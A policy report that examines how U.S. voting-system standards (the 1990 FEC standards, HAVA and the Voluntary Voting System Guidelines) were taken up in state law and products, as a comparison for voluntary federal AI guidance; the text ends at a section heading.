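# Do voluntary federal technical standards get adopted? The record of voting systems, applied to AI

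## How voluntary voting-system guidelines work and how adoption can be measured

States and localities in the United States choose the machines that record and count votes and contract with private vendors to supply them. Federal bodies have published technical standards for this equipment since 1990. The current series is the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG). No federal law requires states to buy machines that meet these guidelines, and states may adopt them in whole, in part or not at all.

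Federal guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) is voluntary in the same way. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal research agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. A unit inside NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates AI models and writes guidance on how to evaluate them. Some observers expect states, customers and courts to turn this guidance into obligations, while others expect companies to adopt only the convenient parts. The voting guidelines are a useful comparison because NIST helps write them too, and because they have been around for decades, long enough to see whether they were adopted.

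### What Congress required and what it left optional

The present arrangement dates back to the 2000 presidential election. Florida officials spent weeks disputing punch-card ballots whose small paper squares voters had only dented or partly detached, and later investigations found other faults in voting equipment around the country. Congress responded with the *Help America Vote Act of 2002* (HAVA).

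It set a short mandatory list, in section 301 of the act, which now stands in the U.S. Code's *Title 52—Voting and Elections*. Since January 1, 2006, every voting system used in a federal election has had to:

- let voters check and correct their choices in private before casting the ballot;
- warn voters who have picked too many candidates for one office (places that use paper ballots or count centrally may substitute voter education and instructions);
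- produce a permanent paper record that officials can audit by hand;
- be accessible to voters with disabilities, with at least one suitable machine at each polling place;
- offer other languages where the Voting Rights Act calls for them;
- keep counting errors within the rate in section 3.2.1 of the federal standards in effect on October 29, 2002.

Each state must also define what counts as a vote on each type of equipment it uses. The Department of Justice can sue to enforce these requirements.

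The error-rate item is unusual because Congress took one provision from a voluntary document and made it binding. The law uses the version in effect on a set date, so later revisions of the guidelines don't change the requirement. The list has no item on security against tampering, and it doesn't require a paper record of each vote that the voter can verify. Karen Shanton, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress, noted in *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems* (2023) that members of every Congress since HAVA passed had proposed requiring such a record.

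Congress put everything else into a voluntary program. It created a small agency, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), to adopt guidelines, accredit test laboratories and certify voting systems, with technical help from NIST. It gave the agency almost no power over states. Section 209 bars the EAC from any action that "imposes any requirement on any State or unit of local government", apart from a narrow exception under the 1993 voter registration act. Section 231 lets each state decide whether to use federally accredited laboratories. Shanton points out that the voluntary documents had been called "standards" until 2002, when HAVA renamed them "guidelines" and used "standards" for the mandatory list.

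### From draft to adopted version

A new version of the VVSG starts in the fifteen-member Technical Guidelines Development Committee, which NIST's director chairs. The director and the EAC's commissioners jointly appoint the other fourteen members, who include members of the EAC's two advisory boards and of the federal board on disability access, two state election directors from different parties, representatives of two standards organizations, and technical experts on voting equipment. On request, NIST does research for the committee on subjects such as computer security, fraud detection and how people handle a ballot.

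The committee only makes recommendations, which the EAC's executive director must consider before submitting a draft to two advisory boards. The Standards Board has 110 state and local election officials, two from each participating state or territory. The Board of Advisors has 35 members, who come from federal agencies and from associations such as those of governors, mayors and county officials, or are nominated by congressional leaders. The commissioners may not vote until the boards have had the draft for 90 days. The EAC must also publish the proposal in the Federal Register, take public comments and offer a public hearing.

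The commissioners then vote. The EAC has four seats, no party may hold more than two, and HAVA requires three votes in favor for any action, so one party's commissioners cannot pass a version by themselves. The three-vote requirement applies even when seats are vacant. With one vacancy, the remaining three commissioners must be unanimous, and with two, the EAC cannot adopt anything.

This has happened repeatedly, most recently in July 2026, when news broke that the president had removed the three remaining commissioners. The fourth had resigned in April. According to the nonprofit Institute for Responsive Government's *Response and Analysis to Election Assistance Commissioners’ Removal* (2026), staff could still certify systems to the versions already adopted, but nobody could adopt a new version.

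The commissioners vote on a long text. Version 2.0 has 15 broad principles, each with a few guidelines under it, and more than 1,000 detailed requirements under those guidelines, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Overview of Voting Systems Testing and Certification in the United States* (2025). One principle is that all voters can use the system regardless of their abilities. The requirements cover details such as the temperature and humidity that the hardware must tolerate. Some requirements also have "test assertions", the specific conditions that a laboratory checks when the wording of a requirement is open to interpretation.

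EAC staff can revise the test assertions with the executive director's approval, but changing any of the thousand requirements takes the votes of three commissioners. In 2016 the drafting committee proposed letting staff revise the requirements too, with commissioners voting only on principles and guidelines, so that technical updates could continue when the commission lacked the votes. The EAC dropped the idea after an internal legal opinion questioned whether HAVA allowed it.

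The commissioners have adopted three versions: 1.0 in 2005, 1.1 in 2015 and 2.0 in 2021. The 90-day review is too short to explain gaps of ten and six years.

### From application to federal certificate

Federal certification is a decision by the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) that a particular voting system meets a particular version of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG). The EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0* describes the procedure.

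To register, the vendor discloses its owners, officers and factories and accepts continuing duties. These include reporting malfunctions in the field and, within five business days of the first delivery, telling the EAC which jurisdictions use its systems.

The vendor then applies for a certificate for one system. The application lists every device in the system, the version of the VVSG that the vendor wants to meet, and the laboratory it has chosen to do the testing. If the EAC has more than one version open for testing, the vendor picks among them, subject to the EAC's agreement. The vendor pays the laboratory and cannot switch to another one midway without the EAC's written consent.

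The laboratories are private, and each has gone through two assessments, described in the Election Assistance Commission (EAC)'s *Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026). NIST's accreditation program assesses technical competence, staff and equipment, while the EAC reviews conflicts of interest, record keeping and financial stability. Accrediting a laboratory or revoking its accreditation requires a vote of the commissioners.

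Before formal testing, the laboratory checks that the system is ready. Testers try to break into it, reviewers read at least 1 percent of the code in each software package, and the laboratory confirms that all parts and documents have arrived. The laboratory then writes a test plan that covers each section of the chosen VVSG version, and the EAC's program director approves or rejects the plan. During testing, the laboratory reports every failure to the EAC, and the vendor must find its root cause. A system goes back to the vendor if 18 months pass without a test report, or if the vendor leaves the work idle for more than 90 days.

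Before testing ends, the laboratory also compiles the vendor's source code itself on a freshly wiped computer. It records a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. An official can later check the software on a county's machine against those fingerprints to see whether anyone has altered it.

The laboratory sends its report to the EAC, whose staff review it. Once the program director approves the report, the laboratory deposits the source code, the compiled software and the build instructions in an EAC repository, and the vendor supplies tools for checking machines in the field. The executive director or a designee issues the certificate only after these steps. Commissioners do not vote on individual systems, so certification can continue while adoption of new guidelines is stalled.

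A certificate covers only the system configurations that the laboratory tested. The EAC does not offer it as an endorsement or a warranty. States can test the system against their own laws and reject it, and state or local officials make the final purchase. If the vendor later changes the system, a laboratory reviews the change, with a shorter process for minor changes that cannot affect how the system counts or performs.

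### Why voluntary guidelines carry weight

Several Congressional Research Service reports explain why the certification program matters even though the federal government doesn't require participation. Many states require some or all of the program under their own laws. Elsewhere, certification reassures officials by providing what the service's *Election Systems* (2024) calls a federal "stamp of approval". Vendors therefore tend to design their products to fit the guidelines. If they do, states without such a law will be offered much the same machines as states that have one.

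In this account, adoption depends mostly on state law, and the EAC's own procedures are consistent with that. A vendor that must alter a certified system just before an election can ask the EAC for an emergency waiver from testing. One condition is that state law requires federal certification of the change, since otherwise the vendor would not need a waiver.

The explanation is plausible, but it describes the program as a whole and includes no measurement of voting machines. Shanton cites a NIST web page and a Senate hearing for the claim about vendors, and an EAC tally of states that use "some or all" of the program for the claim about states. That tally could include both states that require a federal certificate and states that require only a test in an accredited laboratory.

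No vendor ever had a system certified to version 1.1 of the guidelines. In September 2025, more than four years after the commissioners adopted version 2.0, the Congressional Research Service's (CRS) *Executive Order 14248* (2025) listed one system certified to it and two in testing. CRS's figures for the same date therefore show adoption if the measure is whether states and vendors use the federal program, but may not if the measure is whether they use the latest guidelines.

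### Four measures of adoption

"Adopted" therefore needs a definition, and four different things can go by that name.

1. **Named in law.** A statute or regulation mentions the guidance. Anyone can check this by reading the text.
2. **Required by law.** The statute or regulation makes compliance a condition of something, such as approval or purchase. Alaska shows the difference. Its election director may consider whether a machine has federal certification, and may approve one that lacks it, so the state names the federal program without requiring it.
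3. **Met by a product on sale.** At least one product that a buyer can order conforms to the guidance. For voting systems the EAC's list of certificates settles the matter, since each certificate specifies a version.
4. **Met by products in actual use.** Voters cast or count ballots on conforming equipment. This is the hardest to establish. Vendors' delivery reports to the EAC bear on it, as do the EAC's surveys of election offices and the equipment database of Verified Voting, a nonprofit.

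These measures can give very different results, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose the EAC adopts a version 3.0 in 2030. Within two years, twenty states mention it in their election codes. Twelve of them tell officials to consider it, and eight require any system a county buys after 2032 to be certified to it. One vendor gets a system certified in 2033. But the counties in those eight states bought new equipment in 2028, expect it to last at least ten years, and may lawfully keep it because the rule covers only new purchases. In November 2034, twenty states name the version, eight require it for new purchases, and one certified system is on sale. Counting the statutes that name it would put adoption at 40 percent of states, even though no voters use it.

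The gap comes from how long equipment normally stays in use and how the laws are worded, not from rule-breaking or stalling. A later count might well show that it has closed, so an adoption score is hard to interpret without the date of the count.

The stages of adoption can happen in different orders. Vendors can build to a guideline that no state mentions if they think buyers will like the certificate. A legislature can require a version of the guidelines before any product meets it, in which case officials must wait, grant exceptions or amend the law.

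None of these counts is enough by itself to show that the guidance had any effect. If drafters write down what vendors already do, every product on sale and most machines in use will conform on the day of adoption without any vendor having changed its product. A redesign made to pass a new version's tests is much better evidence of influence than a long list of conforming products.

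## The 1990 federal standards and the testing program run by state officials

The first federal standards for voting equipment came out in January 1990, twelve years before HAVA. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which mainly enforces campaign finance law, wrote them. An association of state election directors later organized the testing. By 2001 about three-quarters of the states required voting equipment to meet the standards, at least in part. Most of those rules were already in force during the disputed election of 2000, so this first case is a good test of whether legal adoption leads to better machines at the polls.

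### How the FEC came to write standards

Counties began counting punch-card votes by computer in 1964. In the 1970s, according to NIST's *History of the Voting System Standards Program* (1998), "nearly anyone could cobble together" a voting machine and sell it to local officials, and few states had guidelines for testing one. Members of Congress, election officials and the public worried that officials were losing control of the count and that fraud would become easier. In 1974 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programs for Congress, asked the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) to study the matter.

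In *Effective Use of Computing Technology in Vote-Tallying* (1975), the bureau's Roy Saltman described the problems that officials had met in fourteen elections counted by computer. Most of the trouble came from poor management, such as not testing equipment before election day, and he found no evidence that anyone had altered a program to change a result. He wrote that in many places, specifications for equipment and tests of whether a purchase met them were "strikingly lacking". He concluded that officials should use only models that had passed a test against written design specifications.

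States and counties mostly lacked the technical staff to write such specifications. Congress therefore told the FEC and the bureau to study whether voluntary national standards were feasible. After they reported in 1984, Congress gave the FEC money to begin developing the standards. The work took five and a half years. The FEC spent $285,000 on four contracts and consulted more than 130 people, including vendors, independent experts, and state and local election officials.

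Congress funded the standards, but GAO's *Elections* (2001), a review that congressional committees requested after the 2000 election, found that no federal agency had explicit statutory responsibility for voting equipment standards. The FEC had taken on the role itself.

The 1990 standards covered three kinds of computer-based equipment: punch-card systems, optical scanners that read marks on paper ballots, and direct recording electronic machines, which store votes in memory. They did not cover hand-counted paper ballots or mechanical lever machines. The standards set minimum functions and performance levels and described three stages of testing. In the first, called "qualification", a laboratory checks a model against the federal standards and the vendor's own design. The state then tests the model against state law, and finally the county tests the machines it has bought.

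The FEC also rejected some stricter ideas. In 1988 the National Bureau of Standards had published a second report by Saltman, which recommended ending the use of Votomatic punch cards, a common type in which voters push out pre-cut squares with a stylus. The standards did not ban Votomatic systems or require electronic machines to print a paper confirmation. According to an FEC notice quoted in *FEC Standards and State Law*, a Stanford University student project page, the FEC left out both rules because it did not want to "usurp the authority of states". The page is a secondhand source, but the explanation fits a program that states were free to ignore.

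### Testing under the state election directors

The FEC had planned for NIST to help accredit the laboratories that would test equipment, but that plan fell through (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Voluntary Voting System Guidelines*, 2005). The National Association of State Election Directors (NASED), founded only in 1989, volunteered in 1992 to accredit the laboratories instead, and unpaid auditors made the first visits (Coggins, *Independent Testing of Voting Systems*, 2004). NASED received no federal money for the program (EAC, *Voting System Certification History*).

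The 1990 standards had no national testing program until 1994. That year, NASED accredited Wyle Laboratories to test hardware and the software built into voting machines. The first laboratory that GAO lists for testing other vote-counting software received accreditation in 1997.

To get a model qualified, a vendor applied to a laboratory, which drew up a test procedure from the standards and the vendor's specifications. If the model failed, the vendor could fix it and resubmit it. Once it passed, the laboratory notified the Election Center, a nonprofit that trains election officials. The center gave the model a NASED number and added it to a public list. Every new model or software release was supposed to go through the same process.

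Laboratories told GAO that testing usually took two to three months if the vendor's paperwork was in order. Testing cost from $40,000 for equipment that records and counts votes to $75,000 for software that tabulates votes and manages elections. These were modest sums for the industry. In 2001, Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave Congress an estimate of $150 million to $200 million for the industry's annual sales.

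Vendors were slow to submit systems at first. By November 1998, seven vendors had submitted twelve systems or components. By July 2001, the list included 21 models of voting equipment and 7 election management systems (the software that officials use to prepare ballots and combine results) from 10 vendors. Vendors could fix and resubmit a failed model, which suggests that some changed their products to pass, but GAO gave no figures on how many did so or how large the changes were.

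### How many states required the standards

In March 2001 the Congressional Research Service's *Voting Technologies in the United States* reported that 32 states had adopted the standards in whole or in part. The staff paper for a May hearing, printed in the House Committee on Science's *Improving Voting Technologies* (2001), gave the same figure. At that hearing Douglas Jones, a computer scientist who chaired Iowa's board of voting machine examiners, said that over 20 states required compliance, though he acknowledged that his information might be out of date.

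In October, GAO published the highest count of states that required voting equipment to comply with the standards. Its staff asked the state election director's office in all 50 states and the District of Columbia whether they had this requirement. Thirty-eight, including the District, said yes, but four of those said they followed the standards only in part. GAO did not verify the answers.

Some of the difference may be real growth, since legislatures took up more than 1,400 election bills in the months after the 2000 election. Some of it probably comes from the question, since GAO's 38 measures only what officials reported about state law. An official could truthfully say that the state required the standards even if the rule applied only to new purchases. The House paper notes that many of the 32 states, including Florida, had "grandfathered" older technology, so counties could keep using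 it.

### What a qualified machine had passed

GAO also compared the text of the 1990 standards with a list its staff drew up from the guidelines of the Defense Department and two engineering bodies. The list contained 13 kinds of requirement for a computer system and 3 processes that its developer should follow. The standards covered 11 of the 13 kinds of requirement and none of the processes.

One gap was security. The standards called for access controls and audit records, but they did not define the threats a machine had to withstand, the types of protection it needed, or how to judge whether it was secure. The other gap was human factors. The standards had no requirements to ensure that ordinary voters could use a machine without making mistakes, or that voters with disabilities could use it at all. The missing processes were full documentation, control over changes to the product, and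 quality assurance. GAO checked only whether the standards covered each subject, so the 11 passes don't show that the requirements were good.

The standards also did not cover election management systems. A NASED committee member and the laboratory that tested this software told GAO that they had to interpret the standards to fit it. They had not written these interpretations down or formally passed them to the FEC. NASED had qualified seven of these products, so a state that relied on those results was relying on a laboratory's unwritten judgment.

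NASED's handbook provided for periodic reaccreditation and on-site inspection of the testing laboratories. By 2001 its committee had done neither, because it trusted that its technical advisers would learn of any problems through their regular conversations with laboratory staff. Of the three laboratories then approved to test, only Wyle had full accreditation, and the other two had interim approval.

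Jones told the House Committee on Science that almost every system his board had found deficient had passed the federal tests, and that other states had approved most of them. In one early examination, he asked passers-by on the street to mark several hundred ballots according to the vendor's instructions, then ran the ballots through an optical scanner several times. The counts rarely came within a few percent of each other, although the standards allowed one error in a million. Arkansas, Michigan and North Carolina had already accepted the system.

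The standards gave no method for measuring accuracy, and they named that same make of scanner as an example of hardware whose record was good enough to exempt it from testing. When the board complained, the vendor's representative answered that a mark was valid if the machine detected it and invalid if it didn't, a definition under which the scanner could not be wrong. The board approved the system only after the vendor changed the scanner model and the instructions.

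Another exemption covered unmodified commercial software. In 1998 Iowa's examiners tried a touch-screen machine that ran on Microsoft Windows, which the laboratories did not have to inspect. A recent version of Windows slightly shaded the last button a user had pressed, so each voter could see how the previous one had voted.

Jones was speaking partly from memory and chose his cases to show weaknesses, so we can't infer from them how often the laboratories caught serious faults. A state examiner would rarely have seen the faults they did catch. Still, Jones traced the scanner and Windows problems to particular clauses of the standards, so a laboratory that followed them faithfully could have passed both machines.

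### Nine years without a revision

In February 1997, NASED's leaders asked the FEC commissioners for continued help because the laboratories kept running into matters that the standards did not cover. The FEC began to evaluate the standards that September, and a contractor studied the options. The revision started in July 1999, more than nine years after the standards were published. GAO pointed out that the American National Standards Institute and NIST expect a standard to be revised or reaffirmed at least every five years.

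FEC officials told GAO that they had not kept the standards current because nobody had made them responsible for doing so. The FEC's election office was also short of money. It had five employees and $804,000 of the agency's $40.4 million budget, and voting equipment was only part of its work.

In July 2001, the FEC's chairman and vice chairman replied to a draft of GAO's report. They accepted most of it, including the need for faster work on usability, and agreed that Congress should consider assigning the job explicitly. But they denied that the agency had been slow. Seven years had passed before the evaluation and two more before the revision, but they wrote that the work had been as timely as practical constraints allowed.

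The FEC also defended the new draft, which GAO had called incomplete on security and quality assurance. GAO withdrew the security criticism after the FEC sent further chapters. The FEC said its staff and NASED's committee had discussed the missing quality assurance items and deliberately left them out. GAO noted that the director of the FEC's election office had earlier called the omissions oversights. It printed the FEC's explanation but still recommended adding the items.

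GAO replied that nine years was still too long a delay, whatever the constraints, and that any of the laboratories' interpretations could have prompted an update if the FEC had received them. The two positions are compatible. A small office with no mandate had little reason to reopen a long technical document, so in 2000 states were requiring new equipment to meet a text from 1990. The House Committee on Science paper slightly complicates the FEC's defense because it dates a congressional instruction to develop the standards to 1982, but an instruction to develop standards did not oblige the FEC to maintain them.

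### The 2000 election as a test

Florida had adopted the standards and still could not agree on what many of its ballots meant. Some critics took this as proof that the standards were inadequate. Saltman, who had retired from NIST and also testified in 2001, gave two reasons adoption had not prevented this. The standards had no rules on human factors or on the devices voters use to enter their choices, and much of the equipment was exempt because counties already owned it.

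The exemption for machines already in use matters most for judging the standards. Floridians in Palm Beach County and elsewhere voted on Votomatic machines, a 1964 design. Better standards in 1990 would not have removed these machines unless the state had also set a date to retire them.

The standards could not control ballot layout either, because county officials lay out a new ballot for every election, long after a laboratory has tested the machine. In Palm Beach County, officials had spread the presidential candidates over two facing pages. Maintenance is also done locally. Jones found in experiments that when punched-out scraps built up inside a Votomatic, voters could no longer punch some holes cleanly. Equipment standards also could not have settled how officials should interpret a half-detached square, or corrected the errors in voter registration lists that kept some people from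 voting.

The standards could have addressed other failures. The FEC could have required tests with ordinary voters and polling-place scanners that warned voters who had marked too many candidates. Votomatic cards did not show candidates' names, which were in a booklet on the machine, so voters who took out their cards saw only numbered holes and could not check their choices. A requirement that voters be able to read their own ballots would have kept new machines of this kind off the qualified list.

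National figures also suggest that wide legal adoption did not mean good machines. Ansolabehere's group, a joint project of MIT and the California Institute of Technology, compared the share of ballots that were spoiled, unmarked or uncounted with each type of equipment. The table combines the results he summarized for the committee with usage figures from the Congressional Research Service and GAO's count of qualified models.

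| Equipment | Registered voters, 1998 | Within the 1990 standards | Models qualified by July 2001 | Spoiled, unmarked or uncounted ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-counted paper | 1.6% | No | None | Fewer |
| Lever machines | 18.6% | No | None | Fewer |
| Optical scan | 27.3% | Yes | 6 | Fewer |
| Punch cards | 34.3% | Yes | 1 | More |
| Direct recording electronic | 9.1% | Yes | 14 | More |

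(The remaining 9.1 percent of voters lived in counties with a mixture of equipment.)

The standards did not cover two of the three better-performing technologies. Electronic machines, which made up two-thirds of the qualified models, were among the worse performers. Ansolabehere attributed the differences mainly to the design of ballots and of the controls voters use, which the 1990 standards left out.

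This comparison is between types of machine and does not separate qualified models from older ones of the same type. Qualified electronic machines may have done better than unqualified ones, and the tests may have prevented breakdowns that would have made matters worse. But the figures do rule out reading GAO's 38 as a measure of quality. About a third of voters lived in punch-card counties, while the qualified list contained a single punch-card model. The list mostly showed what vendors were bringing to market, and voters were largely using machines their counties had bought years before.

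### The 2002 revision

In May 2002, the FEC announced that it had approved a new version after two rounds of public comment and a hearing (FEC 2002). According to the overview in the FEC's *Voting Systems Performance and Test Standards*, the new version filled several of the gaps. It covered election management software and strengthened the requirements for audit records. Electronic machines and polling-place scanners now had to alert voters who chose too many candidates or skipped a contest. The Access Board, a federal agency for disability access, supplied requirements for machines that voters with disabilities could use.

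The FEC put usability in an appendix as advice to vendors and officials, with no tests, because it had only begun to develop requirements that a laboratory could check. Unmodified commercial software remained exempt from parts of the testing.

The accuracy rule became clearer. The new target was no more than one error in 10 million ballot positions (the places on a ballot where a vote can go), though a laboratory could accept one in 500,000 in testing. The FEC specified that these rates covered only the machine's errors in handling correctly marked ballots, not mistakes by voters who misread the ballot or marked it faintly. A machine could therefore meet the rule comfortably and still lose many votes in practice. Congress made the FEC's error rate mandatory through HAVA a few months later.

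The Help America Vote Act moved the voting-system work of the Federal Election Commission and the National Association of State Election Directors to the Election Assistance Commission. The Government Accountability Office closed its recommendation on usability after the first Voluntary Voting System Guidelines came out in December 2005, nearly sixteen years after the original standards.

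## How states wrote the guidelines into their laws

Under HAVA each state decides how much of the federal program to require. In 2001 GAO counted state requirements by asking election officials, whereas the EAC's staff read the statutes and regulations. Since 2007 they have published the results in a series of guides that quote the relevant laws, so readers can check how the staff classified each state.

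### Four kinds of state law

The guides use four categories. The July 2025 edition by the Election Assistance Commission quotes these examples:

- HAVA minimum only. State law doesn't require any part of the voluntary program, though machines must still meet the mandatory federal list. The EAC puts Tennessee here. A state official and a state commission "shall approve any voting machine" before a county buys it.
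- Testing to federal standards. The vendor must show that its system meets the federal text. In Kentucky it submits a test report showing that the system "meets all Election Assistance Commission standards".
- Testing by a federally accredited laboratory. Arizona allows only machines "tested and approved by a laboratory that is accredited pursuant to" HAVA.
- Federal certification. The EAC itself must have issued a certificate. In Ohio, equipment that the state certified or a county acquired since December 2008 needs "the most recent federal certification number".

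A state can fall into more than one category. Alabama requires testing to federal standards and also requires an independent laboratory to do the testing. Under the Code of Alabama's *Examination and Certification of Equipment*, the state's voting committee may approve only systems that a testing authority has certified to standards "issued by the Federal Election Commission", which last issued any in 2002.

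Some states in the first category have demanding programs of their own. Florida has a bureau that writes and applies state standards, and California's secretary of state must adopt standards at least as strict as the federal ones. New Jersey, by contrast, still relies on three voting machine examiners, one expert in patent law and two in mechanics.

Requiring a laboratory's approval is weaker than requiring a certificate, because a certificate also depends on the EAC's own review. A state that requires only the laboratory's approval could in principle use a machine that the EAC had refused to certify.

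The certification category also includes states that do not always require a federal certificate. The 2025 table puts eleven states and the District of Columbia in this category. Six of those states (Arkansas, Minnesota, North Carolina, Oregon, Rhode Island and Utah) are in the laboratory category too, and the laws quoted for them accept a laboratory's finding instead. Alabama also has two marks in the table, but a vendor there must satisfy both requirements.

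That leaves Delaware, Georgia, Ohio, Texas and Wyoming. Texas is included because its secretary of state's office told the EAC that the state requires certification, although the EAC notes that the Texas statute doesn't clearly require it.

The table also seems to omit some states from its certification category. West Virginia's statute bars any electronic voting system that lacks approval from the federal agency that issues certificates, yet the EAC lists the state only under testing to federal standards. Nevada is missing from the category too, although a state regulation has county clerks confirm before each federal election cycle that the EAC's program has certified their software. A section of Tennessee law requires EAC certification for new polling-place scanners. The EAC's guide quotes that section in its introduction but lists Tennessee as having no such requirement.

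### How many states require the program

Four editions of the EAC's count are available: *State Requirements and the Federal Voting System Testing and Certification Program*, updated in April 2009; *Categories of State, Territory, and District of Columbia Participation in Federal Voting* (2011); *State Requirements and the U.S. Election Assistance Commission Voting System Testing* (2020); and the 2025 guide. The figures below count the marks in each table, including those for the District of Columbia and the territories.

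| Edition | HAVA minimum only, or no federal requirement | Federal standards | Accredited laboratory | Federal certification | Jurisdictions with any federal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 20 | 10 | 13 | 12 | 35 |
| January 2011 | 20 | 9 | 13 | 13 | 35 |
| September 2020 | 16 | 19 | 25 | 12 | 38 |
| July 2025 | 16 | 19 | 25 | 12 | 38 |

The 35 jurisdictions in 2011 were 34 states and the District of Columbia, and the 38 in 2020 and 2025 were 37 states and the District. From 2020 on, the middle columns add up to more than the total because a state can appear in more than one.

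The text of the 2025 guide puts the number of states that require some aspect of the program at 41, four more than the guide's own table. The EAC doesn't explain the difference. The higher count may include Alaska, California, Mississippi and Tennessee, which the table lists as having only the HAVA minimum, although the guide elsewhere mentions federal agencies or standards in their laws. This is only a guess. The table is the safer source because anyone can compare it with the statutes printed after it.

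Between 2011 and 2020 the number of states on the EAC's list rose from 34 to 37. Arkansas, Kansas, Michigan and West Virginia joined, and California left after writing its own standards into law. Some of this growth came from changes in how the EAC's staff read the laws. In 2009 they had removed Michigan because its statute required a laboratory accredited by the state election directors' association and didn't mention federal standards. The 2025 guide quotes a similar requirement but counts Michigan as a laboratory state.

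Kansas is a doubtful addition too. The statute quoted for it requires systems to comply with HAVA and other federal laws on voting equipment, which they would have to do anyway. In 2009 the EAC looked at a similar clause in Arkansas law and recorded the state as having no federal requirement.

The categories also changed. In 2009 and 2011 each state went into a single category, and the first category was meant for laws that didn't mention any federal agency, laboratory or standard. The EAC's web page *Voting Equipment* still used that definition in January 2019. By September 2020 the first category covered laws that don't explicitly require federal testing or certification, even if they mention it.

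The change matters most for certification. The total went from 13 states in 2011 to 12 in 2025, but only six of the original 13 remain in that category: Delaware, Georgia, North Carolina, Ohio, Utah and Wyoming. Without comparing the old and new laws, we can't tell how many of the others relaxed their requirements and how many the EAC reclassified. For the same reason, the fact that GAO counted 38 states in 2001 and the EAC counted 38 in 2025 doesn't show that state laws stayed the same.

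The 2020 and 2025 tables are identical, although the commissioners adopted version 2.0 of the guidelines between those years. The categories record whether a state uses the federal program, not which version of the guidelines it requires, so a state can stay in the same category while accepting systems built to twenty-year-old guidelines. The required version depends on how the state's law cites the guidelines.

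### Fixed and rolling references

A law can cite a standard by fixed reference, which means one dated version, or by rolling reference, which means whatever version is current. HAVA's rule on counting errors uses a fixed reference to the standards of October 2002. The Code of Alabama (2023) contains a copy of that rule with the date changed to June 19, 2003.

When a state's law cites a specific version of the guidelines, legislators can read the text before they adopt it, and vendors know what they must build. New York's regulations cite the 2005 guidelines, and Colorado's statute cites the 2002 standards. But someone in the state has to notice when the cited version goes out of date and then change the law.

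A law that lists specific versions can fall out of date. Indiana's statute, as quoted in the 2025 guide, accepts systems that meet the 2002 standards, the 2005 guidelines or the 2015 guidelines, but it doesn't list version 2.0. A vendor with a version 2.0 certificate would have to show that its machine also met one of the older standards, or wait for the legislature to add version 2.0.

South Dakota's rule requires certification to the 2015 guidelines, but no vendor ever had a system certified to that version. Taken literally, the rule kept every new system out of the state. The EAC's summary of the state's process refers to the 2002 standards instead, so officials may not apply the rule literally.

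A law that refers to the latest version of the standards avoids this maintenance. Connecticut uses whichever federal standards are "most current" when its secretary of the state approves a machine. New Mexico requires compliance with the most recent guidelines that the EAC has "adopted and implemented". But such a law may require a new version before anyone sells a machine that meets it.

Kentucky's legislature planned for that risk. If the EAC has amended its standards within the past 36 months, the state board may still approve a system that meets the previous ones, but it must first consider how this would affect election security and what an upgrade would cost. The commissioners adopted version 2.0 in February 2021, so the grace period ended in February 2024. Nineteen months later, CRS listed only one system certified to that version. On a strict reading, Kentucky's law stopped the board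 from approving almost any new system, even after a three-year grace period.

Some states wrote their rules to cover future versions of the federal standards but tied them to the FEC. The Texas rule covers the FEC's standards and any successor document "developed and promulgated by the FEC". Massachusetts cites the FEC's 1990 standards "as they may be amended from time to time". Congress has since moved the job of writing standards from the FEC to the EAC, so these clauses can follow new versions only if state officials treat the EAC's guidelines as the FEC's.

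States can also drop a rolling reference. In 2009, Colorado had a rule under which it "automatically" adopted each new federal version, and its statute also covered future EAC standards. As quoted in 2025, the statute mentions only the 2002 standards.

Some states also provide for the case where no federally approved laboratory is available. Georgia's rule lets the secretary of state choose another agency to run the tests. Indiana's election commission may choose a substitute if an accredited laboratory can't do the work. Michigan's much looser law lets the manufacturer certify its own system, in a manner that the state canvassing board prescribes, if no accredited testing authority exists. Because the statute defines accreditation by reference to the state election directors' association, which no longer runs the program, a literal reader could argue that this exception already applies.

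### What one new version changes in three states

The *VVSG FAQ* from the voting-machine vendor Election Systems & Software (ES&S) describes a version 2.1 of the guidelines as under review at the EAC. If the agency regains its commissioners, they could adopt it.

Nothing would change in Alabama, where the statute would still name the FEC. The state's Electronic Voting Committee has already had to decide what that wording means now. Its *Request for Proposal FY2019-06 Electronic Vote Counting System* (2019) required systems to meet the "2002 or later" federal guidelines, so version 2.1 would become one more acceptable choice, alongside every version back to 2002.

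The committee's decisions fit that reading. Its members unanimously certified an ES&S system after a laboratory found that it met the 2005 guidelines (version 1.0), according to the Alabama Electronic Voting Committee's *Minutes of the Called Meeting* (2017). In March 2026, five years after the EAC adopted version 2.0, ES&S presented another system tested to version 1.0.

The Alabama Electronic Voting Committee's draft *Minutes of the Called Meeting* (2026) record no question about the age of those guidelines. The state's elections director did ask for a delay, because he wanted the vendor's documents to show that the system complied with the legislature's 2023 requirement for paper ballots and its ban on modems and internet connections. The state had updated its own rules but not its reference to the federal guidelines.

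The Ohio Administrative Code's *Certification; mandatory requirements* (2025) requires a laboratory to certify a machine to the newest guidelines "for which laboratories are certified to test". Federal adoption of version 2.1 would therefore have no effect in Ohio until the EAC also accredited a laboratory to test to it. After that, a vendor seeking state approval for a new machine would have to meet version 2.1.

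The Ohio Revised Code's *Certification of voting and tabulating equipment* lets counties keep using equipment that meets either the newest guidelines or the FEC's 2002 standards. Read without that provision, the state's rule could apply in full to machines counties already own, since it covers use as well as purchase. The section also eases the certification-number requirement when counties buy more of the machines they already use, as long as they are replacing broken ones or adding to their stock and aren't changing their main system. An Ohio county could therefore keep an old system going for years, even though the state's law is one of the country's stricter ones.

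In Arizona, the version a new system had to meet would depend on which versions the EAC kept open for testing, because the statute requires an accredited laboratory's approval but doesn't name a version. As long as laboratories could still test new systems to version 2.0, a vendor could sell a system tested to that version in Arizona. If the EAC later closed version 2.0 to new systems, vendors would have to move to 2.1, without any action by Arizona's legislature. Arizona's law therefore works like a rolling reference, except that its requirement changes when the EAC retires an old version rather than when it adopts a new one.

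In all three states voters would use the same machines the day after adoption as the day before.

### The objection to following future federal rules

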